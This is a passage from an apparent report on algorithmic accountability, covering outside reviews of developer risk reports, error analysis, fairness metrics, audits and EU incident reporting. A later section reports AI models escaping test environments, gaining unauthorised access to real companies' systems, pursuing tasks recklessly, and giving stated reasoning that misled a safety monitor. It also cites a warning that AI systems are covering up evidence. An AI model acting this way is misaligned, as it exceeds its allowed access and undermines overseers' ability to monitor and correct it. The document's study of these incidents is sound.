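Outside reviewers can also find plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions. It agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.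 Such a revision is the updating step in Kun's account of accountability, though applied here to a document.

Such reviews also have clear limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could test whether the argument held together, but they could not check the underlying facts. If Anthropic had overlooked a dangerous behaviour, it would have been missing from the report and the reviewers could not have examined it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

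In November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had supplied extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. METR's greater access therefore left the public with conclusions it could not check, much as the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets lets an authority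 see information that the applicant may not see.

Under that procedure, however, the authority has legal powers and the company cannot choose which authority to deal with. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

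METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. But in Bovens's terms, METR can only ask questions and pass judgement. It has no authority to impose consequences, which have to come from somebody else, such as a regulator, a customer or Anthropic's own board. A lender that hired a reviewer on the same terms could learn that its assessment was poorly argued and still launch the system.

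## Error analysis and the investigation of failures

Once the lender's system is running, somebody can check its decisions against the facts. In error analysis, the analyst usually defines what counts as an error, establishes the truth for a set of cases, counts the errors by type, splits them by group, looks for clusters, traces the cause of each cluster, then fixes the fault and tests again. The first two steps cause much of the trouble, although they look trivial.

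### Defining and counting errors

The lender could mean two things by an error. A refusal is a prediction error if the applicant would have repaid the loan, and a processing error if the lender would have decided differently by applying its own rule to the correct facts. If the refused applicant did miss a payment, the lender processed her case correctly, even if she would have repaid. Processing errors are easier to find because a reviewer can compare the file with the original documents without waiting to see who defaults.

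Suppose the lender's staff recheck last year's 10,000 decisions in this way and find 800 wrong, or 8%.

| | Lender accepted | Lender refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have accepted | 7,200 | 500 | 7,700 |
| Should have refused | 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Total | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The 500 wrongful refusals are 5% of all decisions, 6.5% of the people the lender should have accepted (the false positive rate) and 20% of the refusals. The lender could truthfully publish any of these figures, but someone who has just been refused would want the last one.

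The reviewers make mistakes too. If they misjudge 3% of cases, independently of the model, then about 280 of the 800 "errors" are their own and the system's true error rate is about 5.3%. A second reviewer should therefore recheck the 800 disagreements and a sample of the agreements, without knowing what the first reviewer or the model decided. Reviewers who see the model's decision first tend to agree with it, which makes the error count too low. The rest of this example assumes that the 800 errors are real.

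### Splitting the errors by group

Disaggregated evaluation measures error separately for each group or type of case. Suppose a lender makes 800 errors among 10,000 applicants, an overall rate of 8%. It makes 480 of them among the 8,000 applicants who are 25 or older, a rate of 6%, and 320 among the 2,000 who are under 25, a rate of 16%. The overall rate does not show this difference because four fifths of the applicants are in the older group, which keeps the average close to that group's rate.

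The best-known evaluation of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies not named in the first audit had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group, so much of the improvement seems to have been a response to the publicity.

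Small groups give imprecise results. Among 100 applicants with 16 errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 9% to 23%. For all 2,000 younger applicants it runs from about 14% to 18%. Looking at many small groups also produces false alarms. If the lender divided its 10,000 applicants into 100 groups of 100, and every group had a true error rate of 8%, there would still be a 44% chance that at least one group showed 16 errors or more. An analyst who finds a bad subgroup by searching should confirm it on new cases before anyone acts on it.

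### From a cluster to a cause

A random error, such as a clerk's typing slip, follows no pattern, while a systematic error recurs in every case that shares some feature. They need different remedies, since a second clerk will catch most typing slips, but running the same model twice will only repeat a systematic error. A scoring model always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are random only in the sense that nobody has found a feature that predicts them.

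Analysts often look for patterns in a model's errors by reading a few dozen and sorting them into groups. Software can search much more widely. *Slice Finder* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) checks combinations of features in a table and reports those for which a model does significantly worse, correcting for the number of combinations tried. Images and text have no ready-made columns to combine, so *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) converts each case into a list of numbers that captures its content, groups similar cases with similar errors and describes each group in words. In 1,235 tests with known clusters of errors, it found 36% of the clusters, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

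People then have to interpret the clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 users the clusters that two such methods had found and asked them what the model was getting wrong. The methods helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but users still struggled to form correct hypotheses.

In the lender's case, suppose a search finds that 200 of the 320 errors among younger applicants involve a settled debt reported by a small credit bureau that covers student accounts. This is only a correlation, so to test whether the debt entries caused the errors, the lender corrects them in those 200 files, changes nothing else and runs the model again. If all 200 refusals become approvals, the entries caused them. Someone then has to find out why the entries were wrong. Perhaps the bureau changed its code for settled debts and nobody updated the lender's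 import software, in which case retraining the model would have wasted money.

Without these errors, younger applicants would have an error rate of 6%, the same as older ones. The lender should rerun all 10,000 cases after the repair, including those it originally decided correctly, because the new import software might read some unpaid debts as settled. It should also test the repair on new applications. It must still reopen the 200 refusals, since the repair doesn't change decisions already sent to applicants.

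### The outcomes nobody sees

Prediction errors are harder to count because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It arises because past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

In the trial in which the lender accepted 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores, 173 of the 250 people above the threshold repaid. At that rate, about 1,730 of the 2,500 applicants the lender refuses each year would have repaid. Its ordinary records contain none of these mistaken refusals and show only that about 9% of accepted borrowers default. Retraining the model on those records cannot correct it, because they contain no evidence about the people whose risk it overstates.

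A trial of this kind is the most reliable remedy, but it costs money. If a good loan earns one unit and a default loses four, the applicants who scored between 0.20 and 0.40 earned the lender 15 units and those above 0.40 lost it 150. The trial therefore cost the lender 135 units overall. It also left 77 people in default on loans they would not otherwise have received. Testing only applicants just above the threshold is much cheaper, but the lender learns nothing about the rest.

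Differences between human decision-makers can sometimes replace an experiment. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City, where chance largely determined which judge heard a case. Lenient judges released some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, so the researchers could observe what those defendants did. They estimated that following an algorithm's risk ranking could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. A lender that applies one model to everybody can't use this method, because its decisions don't vary between decision-makers.

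The lender could also ask a credit bureau whether the people it refused borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This is cheap, but people another lender accepted are probably better risks than those every lender refused. The cheapest method, which credit analysts call reject inference, estimates the missing outcomes from accepted borrowers with similar features. It assumes that refused and accepted people with the same features behave alike, which is often what is in doubt.

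### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Even complete outcome data are misleading if they measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) describes a famous example. US hospitals used commercial software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments. The software did not use race as an input. At the hospital studied, patients with risk scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

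The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. If equally sick patients had had equal access, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

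The software predicted the cost of care well. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found this fault because they could also compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have revealed it.

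To confirm the cause, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. A target that combined cost and health reduced this excess by 84%.

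A lender could make a similar mistake by counting a loan as a default whenever a payment is 30 days late. People with irregular wages would look like bad risks even if they always paid in the end, and an error analysis using the same definition would count the model's predictions of default as correct.

### Why error rates and calibration conflict

People who agree on which of a system's predictions were wrong may still disagree about whether the errors are fair. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not rearrested within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a score indicated much the same risk for both groups. Among defendants with a medium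 or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were rearrested.

Both sides' figures were correct. To see how, suppose the lender's model gives every applicant a risk of either 0.10 or 0.40 and is perfectly calibrated for two groups of 1,000. The lender refuses everyone rated 0.40.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 0.10 | 500 | 800 |
| Applicants at 0.40 | 500 | 200 |
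| Would default | 250 (25%) | 160 (16%) |
| Refused applicants who would default | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 300 of 750 (40%) | 120 of 840 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 250 (20%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |

A refused applicant from either group has the same chance of defaulting. But a good borrower from group A is almost three times as likely to be refused as a good borrower from group B, simply because more of group A scores 0.40. Chouldechova derived the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

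$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the base rate (the share of the group that would default) and PPV is the share of refused applicants who would default. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score can be calibrated in both groups and balance both kinds of error only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

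The dispute is therefore about which equality matters. The argument for ProPublica's measure is that people who would never reoffend have an interest in avoiding a high score, and COMPAS gave high scores to such people more often when they were Black. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates depend on who else is in the group. If another 1,000 people from group B applied and all scored 0.10, the group's false positive rate would drop from 14% to 7%, even though the lender treated nobody differently. The lender could equalise the rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but people with the same risk would then get different decisions.

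Calibration doesn't settle the matter either, because COMPAS was checked against arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are partly wrong, and a score can be calibrated to arrests while overstating Black defendants' risk of committing crimes. The impossibility results explain why some gap must remain when base rates differ, but they don't excuse faults that an operator can repair, such as the lender's 200 misread debts.

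### Equal totals in a Barcelona job agency

Real decisions often involve several steps and people, so an audit of the software alone can miss where people drop out. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines five years of records from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An analyst there turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, runs the search on a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends a shortlist to the employer. The data contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs.

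Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting looked less equal.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
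| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

US practice treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, although EU law has no such threshold. Women were also matched with lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data. Galdón-Clavell can't tell whether the agency failed to reach them or somebody removed them from the dataset.

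The totals look equal and the parts unequal partly because they were compared at different stages. In 2017, shortlisting rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points even without a split by salary, so an auditor who looked at that stage would have noticed the gap. By 2022 it was below 1.3 points. Overall shortlisting rates had halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, but the gap shrank by a larger proportion. An audit of either year alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to the other. The significance tests may also overstate certainty, since the same person can appear in many pairings.

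The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. The records lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and 24% did not state gender. Analysts had not recorded their search terms or their reasons for rejecting people, and employers had not reported back on the shortlists. TalentClue's matching method was a trade secret that even the agency had not seen. The gaps could have come from the candidates' backgrounds, the software or the analysts, and nobody can now rerun the searches to find out.

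### What data an auditor needs

Barcelona Activa cooperated, but outside auditors often have to accept whatever data an operator will release, and privacy is a common reason for releasing little. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one that predicted reoffending and one that predicted healthcare coverage. The auditor received either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Although the auditor only had to compare outcomes between groups, one of the simplest tasks in auditing, common ways of reducing or anonymising individual records could greatly increase the auditor's errors.

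If the lender releases a random 5% of its records, the auditor gets about 100 applicants under 25 and can say only that their error rate is between 9% and 23%. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures to conceal whether any individual is in the data. Noise of about ten in either direction would barely change a count of 320 errors, but it could turn a count of 16 into 6 or 26. Synthetic data, which consists of computer-generated records of artificial people who resemble the real ones, may lose unusual cases, and Zaccour and colleagues note that these are more likely to belong to minorities.

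Summary statistics protect privacy well and can be accurate, but they cover only what the operator has already chosen to examine. A table of errors by age would show the gap between 6% and 16% but would not lead anyone to the student accounts. To find those, the auditor needs individual records with the inputs, outputs and correct decisions. The lender could provide these on its own premises or under a duty of confidentiality.

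### Reporting serious incidents

Routine samples seldom contain rare and severe failures, so regulators depend on someone reporting them. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports, which rarely include the system's instructions or logs.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The developer must report once it has established that its system probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after it or the operator learns of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of infrastructure. The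 developer may send an incomplete report first.

After an incident, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without this rule, a developer could retrain the model the day after an incident and make the failure impossible to reproduce.

The duty to report works better for visible failures than for dispersed ones. The lender's 200 wrongful refusals might breach rules against age discrimination, but nobody would know there was anything to report until somebody had split the errors by age and traced the cluster.

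The European Commission put draft guidance and a reporting template out for consultation in September 2025, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025). Article 73 was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since changed the timetable. The Council gave the change final approval in June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)), and Galdón-Clavell gives the new deadline for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The reporting duty will presumably have little practical effect before then.

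Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI told the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

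### Finding the step at which an agent failed

An investigator who wants to know why an AI agent failed may have to read a log of hundreds of steps. Suppose the lender's agent fetches the credit report of someone with the same name as the applicant at step 3, correctly adds up the debts in that report at step 9 and refuses the applicant at step 12. The refusal harms the applicant, but the mistake that caused it is at step 3.

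In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, had people mark the agent and step responsible, and tested whether language models could identify both. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the best result for the exact step was 14.2%. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) raised the figure for steps by instructing the model to infer a cause, propose a correction and predict what would have followed. This method found the right step in 47% of the logs from automatically built systems and 29% of those from more complex, hand-built ones.

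Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so current models may do better. At these rates, such a tool can suggest where an investigator should look first, but it isn't reliable enough to establish who is to blame. The lender can test a suggestion by correcting step 3, letting the agent continue from there many times and counting how often it still refuses the applicant. But some failures have no single decisive step.

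### A developer investigates its own models

Anthropic used this kind of test in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic published its first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. At the time, it regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning text. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

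The question is hard because a harmful action does not reveal its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers looking into alarming behaviour by AI systems have mostly found harmless explanations, but here the initial, harmless explanation did not hold up.

Anthropic's staff gathered evidence in four ways: they read the models' reasoning text, inserted questions into the recorded runs, examined the models' internal activity, and edited the records and reran the models from the edited point. Each method has weaknesses. Reasoning text can be incomplete, the models' answers to the inserted questions changed with the wording, and the tools for reading internal activity can produce false descriptions. The reruns started in the middle of a record that might already contain misconduct, which could encourage more of it.

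The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence in isolation, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in its reasoning text for about 1% of its actions. Adding signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of runs that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by that route.

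A similar test on Claude Opus 4.7 pointed to a different cause. Its reasoning text had described the target as real from the start, and further proof that the target was real made no difference. But a notice prohibiting access reduced the share of runs that continued from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit operator instruction reduced it to zero. The models therefore needed different corrections, although the incidents looked alike from outside.

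Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence with a bias towards continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no aim beyond the assigned task. It could not find a single root cause in the training. However, Mythos 5's final training had left out some exercises that teach a model to respect limits, partly because staff found the resulting version more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only when they wrote in their reasoning that the environment was simulated, which was correct in this test.

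A model's reasoning text can be misleading evidence. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. The model's stated justification had misled the monitor in the same way it had misled Anthropic in July.

Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can judge whether the quotations from it are representative. But they cannot examine the training data, repeat the measurements of internal activity or verify the search for further incidents, which covered about 481 million records. Nor can they easily check the language models that Anthropic used to classify most of the results. Anthropic warns against relying on the absolute rates and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions.

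Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, that gives METR access to further records and to staff who may share confidential information. The arrangement was useful before the investigation began. While assembling records for METR, Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, which its first search of roughly 141,000 records had missed.

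According to The Decoder, METR says such an investigation requires running every model involved, seeing complete records and interviewing staff, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident was much smaller. Three people spent six days at the company and concentrated on a single week in July (beSpacific, 2026). They did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation process.

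All these inquiries depend on records that the system under investigation has not altered. In October, METR warned on its *Updates* page that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure. A lender that lets an agent handle applications should therefore store the logs where the agent cannot change them.

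## Combining the four tools in one test of responsibility

An investigator with complete logs may establish why a system harmed someone, but a regulator must then decide whether the operator deserves a penalty and how severe it should be. In their 2018 report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, New and Castro proposed a test for this decision that can use all four tools as evidence. They offered it as an alternative to broad new rules for algorithms. The test is meant to punish careless operators without discouraging careful ones.

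### From a breach to a penalty

In New and Castro's scheme, an accountable operator can verify that its system works as intended, with controls such as transparency, explanations, confidence measures and procedural regularity. It can also identify and rectify harmful outcomes through impact assessments, error analysis and tests for bias. Operators choose the controls that suit their system, and most would need several. In Bovens's terms the regulator is the forum, but it gets involved only after something has gone wrong. The refused applicant has no role beyond whatever rights other laws give her.

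Suppose the lender's 200 refusals over misread debts broke an existing law and caused significant harm, which are the conditions for starting the test. The regulator first examines whether the lender had effective controls to verify that its model worked as the lender intended. A lender that had no controls, or only token ones, can expect a heavier penalty. If the controls were thorough, the regulator can probably rule out negligence and intent to harm. The regulator then examines whether the lender could find and correct harmful outcomes. A lender that never rechecked its refusals would fail this second examination, and the regulator could increase the penalty for irresponsibility.

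A lender with good controls of both kinds may still have harmed 200 people in good faith. New and Castro would then have the regulator weigh the harm against the system's benefits. They cite a 1980 policy statement in which the US Federal Trade Commission said it would not pursue an unfair business practice if the benefits to consumers or competition outweighed the harm. They argue that if regulators punished every harm severely, regardless of how careful the operator had been, operators would stop using algorithms.

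The result depends on which benefits the regulator counts. It would make more sense to compare the harm from the 200 wrongful refusals with the cost of preventing it than with the benefit of the 7,500 loans the lender's model approves each year. The lender could have approved the same loans and avoided the harm by updating its import software. Comparing the refusals with total approvals may also make them look minor, and the same 200 refusals would look even more minor at a lender ten times the size.

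According to a summary by the think tank ITIF, New later argued that governments should hold companies accountable for outcomes instead of regulating how their algorithms work. The test does this only in part, because a bad outcome opens the case but the operator's controls largely determine the penalty. Two lenders that wrongly refuse the same number of people could therefore receive very different penalties. That seems defensible, since it gives a lender a reason to install controls before anything goes wrong.

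### Complexity and importance

Stapp (2018), writing for the Niskanen Center, another US think tank, praised the scheme in *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?* but noted that it deals with discipline after an injury and that regulators and industry should also consider what to do before one. Stapp proposed a grid based on the algorithm's complexity and the decision's importance. Unimportant decisions probably need no new rules, however complex the algorithm. For important decisions, some explanation may be worthwhile if the algorithm is simple, while the law might have to require confidence measures, proof of procedural regularity or error analysis if it is complex.

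Stapp called the grid a work in progress. It sensibly lets other evidence compensate when an explanation is hard to obtain. But even if the lender's model is complex, the applicant still needs reasons for the decision, and US credit law entitles her to them.

The grid also wrongly implies that a simple algorithm needs less testing. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple set of rules that the Dutch education agency DUO used from 2012 to 2023 to help decide which students to check. The rules contributed to indirect discrimination for over a decade. Anyone with access could have read them, but to see which students a rule selects in practice, somebody has to apply it to real students and compare the results across groups. The audit used a method that looks for such differences without demographic data, which many operators lack. The importance of a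 decision should therefore determine whether an operator has to analyse errors, however simple the algorithm is.

### Lawful harm, unnoticed harm and missing evidence

A system can do what its operator intends and still treat people unfairly. The hospital software that ranked patients by their expected costs predicted those costs well, so an accurate explanation and well-calibrated scores would only have confirmed that it worked as designed. To address harmful intentions, New and Castro rely on existing laws, which they say already prohibit discrimination whether or not the operator uses an algorithm. However, wanting to predict costs is not a harmful intention, and a harmful result may not break any law.

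New and Castro recognise this problem. They give the example of a jobs website whose advertising algorithm ignores race but uses postcodes, and so shows some vacancies mainly to people of one race. The operator may not notice, and may not have clearly broken the law. Their test starts with a breach, so it would never apply to this operator. The gap has widened for US lenders since the CFPB stopped recognising discriminatory effects as a breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

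New and Castro suggest investigating harm that breaks no rule in the way that air accidents are investigated. When a plane crashes in the United States, investigators publish safety recommendations even if nobody broke a regulation. A similar inquiry could follow a death like that of the pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018. Operators would have a reason to adopt the recommendations, because doing so would help them show that they act responsibly. This would work for crashes, which are hard to miss, but 200 refusal letters sent to 200 different addresses would not prompt an inquiry, because nobody would see them together.

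New and Castro mostly rely on operators to notice such harm themselves, because errors cost them money, as when a bank refuses a good borrower. For the lender in our example, this incentive is weak. The lender gains one unit on a good loan and loses four on a default. About 9% of accepted applicants default, so each accepted loan earns about 0.53 units on average. If the 200 applicants with misread debts would have repaid as often as other accepted borrowers, refusing them costs the lender about 107 units a year. That is less than 3% of the roughly 4,000 units it earns from its 7,500 loans, and the loss never appears in its accounts.

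They do accept that market forces are sometimes too weak, above all in government, where an agency does not bear the consequences of its bad decisions. They would allow narrow mandates in such cases. Legislators might require courts to use only algorithms with published code, and require agencies to conduct thorough impact assessments before using algorithms to administer benefits. Judging by the lender's figures, a private company may need similar pressure when others bear most of the cost of its errors.

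The operator may also not have the evidence. New and Castro hold operators, not developers, responsible because a biased program harms nobody until someone uses it. But the job agency in Barcelona had never seen the matching method of the platform it used, and a lender that rents a language model cannot examine the model's parameters. New and Castro expect the market to solve this too. If regulators punish operators that cannot account for their systems, operators will prefer developers that supply the necessary tools. They also suggest that an outside expert could inspect code under a confidentiality agreement.

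This is plausible where operators have several developers to choose from and know what to ask for. But every operator would have to discover the same fault separately. The manufacturer of the hospital software could test for bias on far more patients than one hospital, and correct the product for all its customers. This is a good reason to give developers duties of their own, as the EU AI Act does when it requires them to investigate serious incidents.

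### How the tools support each other

New and Castro list the tools separately and leave operators to combine them. The tools differ in what they can establish and who can use the results.

| Tool | Question it answers | Timing | Who produces the evidence | Who can use it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | What led to this decision? | With the decision or afterwards | The operator, often with the developer's software | The person affected, a reviewer | Whether the decision was justified or how the system treats other people |
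| Confidence measure | How far can someone rely on this output? | At the moment of decision | The developer or operator, who must check it against outcomes | A reviewer, the operator | Which confident outputs are wrong, or whether the threshold is fair |
| Impact assessment | Whom might the system harm, and what will the operator do about it? | Before launch and during use | The operator, with information from the developer | Regulators and courts, and the public if the operator publishes it | Harms that nobody anticipated, or whether the safeguards work |
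| Error analysis | How often is the system wrong, for whom and why? | During tests and after decisions | The operator, or an auditor with access to its records | The operator, regulators, auditors | Errors whose true outcome nobody knows |

Analysts can use an impact assessment to decide which groups to test. If the lender's assessment lists young people with student accounts as a group at risk, an analyst can examine errors in their cases from the first month.

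Error analysis can then lead the lender to correct its scores or move its threshold. Recalibration would put people like the refused applicant below the threshold. The corrected scores also determine which cases are uncertain enough to send to a loan officer, who needs a full explanation of each one. When the officer reverses a refusal because the applicant has a receipt for a settled debt, the analyst should hear about it. If the same reason keeps coming up, the next impact assessment should cover it.

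If the lender chooses cases for review before it corrects the scores, its officers will spend their time on the wrong cases and report back only on those.

The tools can also expose each other's failures. LIME revealed that a model relied on the word "Posting", which was not apparent from an accuracy figure. Repeated runs revealed that postcodes influenced a language model's output, which was not apparent from its reasoning text. A confidence record can contradict an impact assessment. If the assessment states that a person will review doubtful cases, but the record shows that the system has classed no cases as doubtful in six months, that safeguard does not exist.

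Explaining a model does not explain the rest of the procedure in which it is used. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* studied a model that a major Dutch city once used to help officials detect welfare fraud. It argues that explanations should cover the whole decision-making system, including the institutions around the model. Someone whose benefit application leads to a home visit may want to know who ordered the visit and on what authority. The model's features cannot show either.

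The four tools can also fail together if they rely on the same record. Suppose a credit bureau wrongly lists a settled debt as unpaid. The explanation will accurately cite the debt, and the model may assign its prediction high confidence. An analyst who compares the decision with the bureau's file will count it as correct, and the impact assessment will describe the bureau as a reputable source. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as the applicant's receipt, can reveal the error. The tools are also little help in deciding whether an organisation should use prediction at all for a particular kind of decision, which became the main dispute in Amsterdam.

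### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam spent several years developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in a national scandal over childcare benefits, and the government resigned in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained the model and much of its documentation from the city and published their findings in 2025.

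Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, describes the existing procedure, in which a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. They can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was to take over the caseworker's first screening, flagging fewer people but finding errors in a larger share of them. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive too much have to pay it back, so preventing mistakes was also meant to protect applicants.

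The city used all four tools. For explanations, it chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that people can read, with 15 features such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and postcode. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, lists assessments of the system's effects on data protection and human rights, along with other risk analyses, and describes the human checks. One employee would confirm that a flagged case deserved investigation, another would investigate and a third would decide. All three would receive training on how to avoid trusting the model too much. For error analysis, the city tested the model for bias and, unusually, tested its own caseworkers in the same way.

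The city also consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) reports that the council objected to features such as year of birth, to the use of so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities, and to the lack of democratic control. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The city removed potentially discriminatory features but continued the project.

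#### Choosing what to equalise

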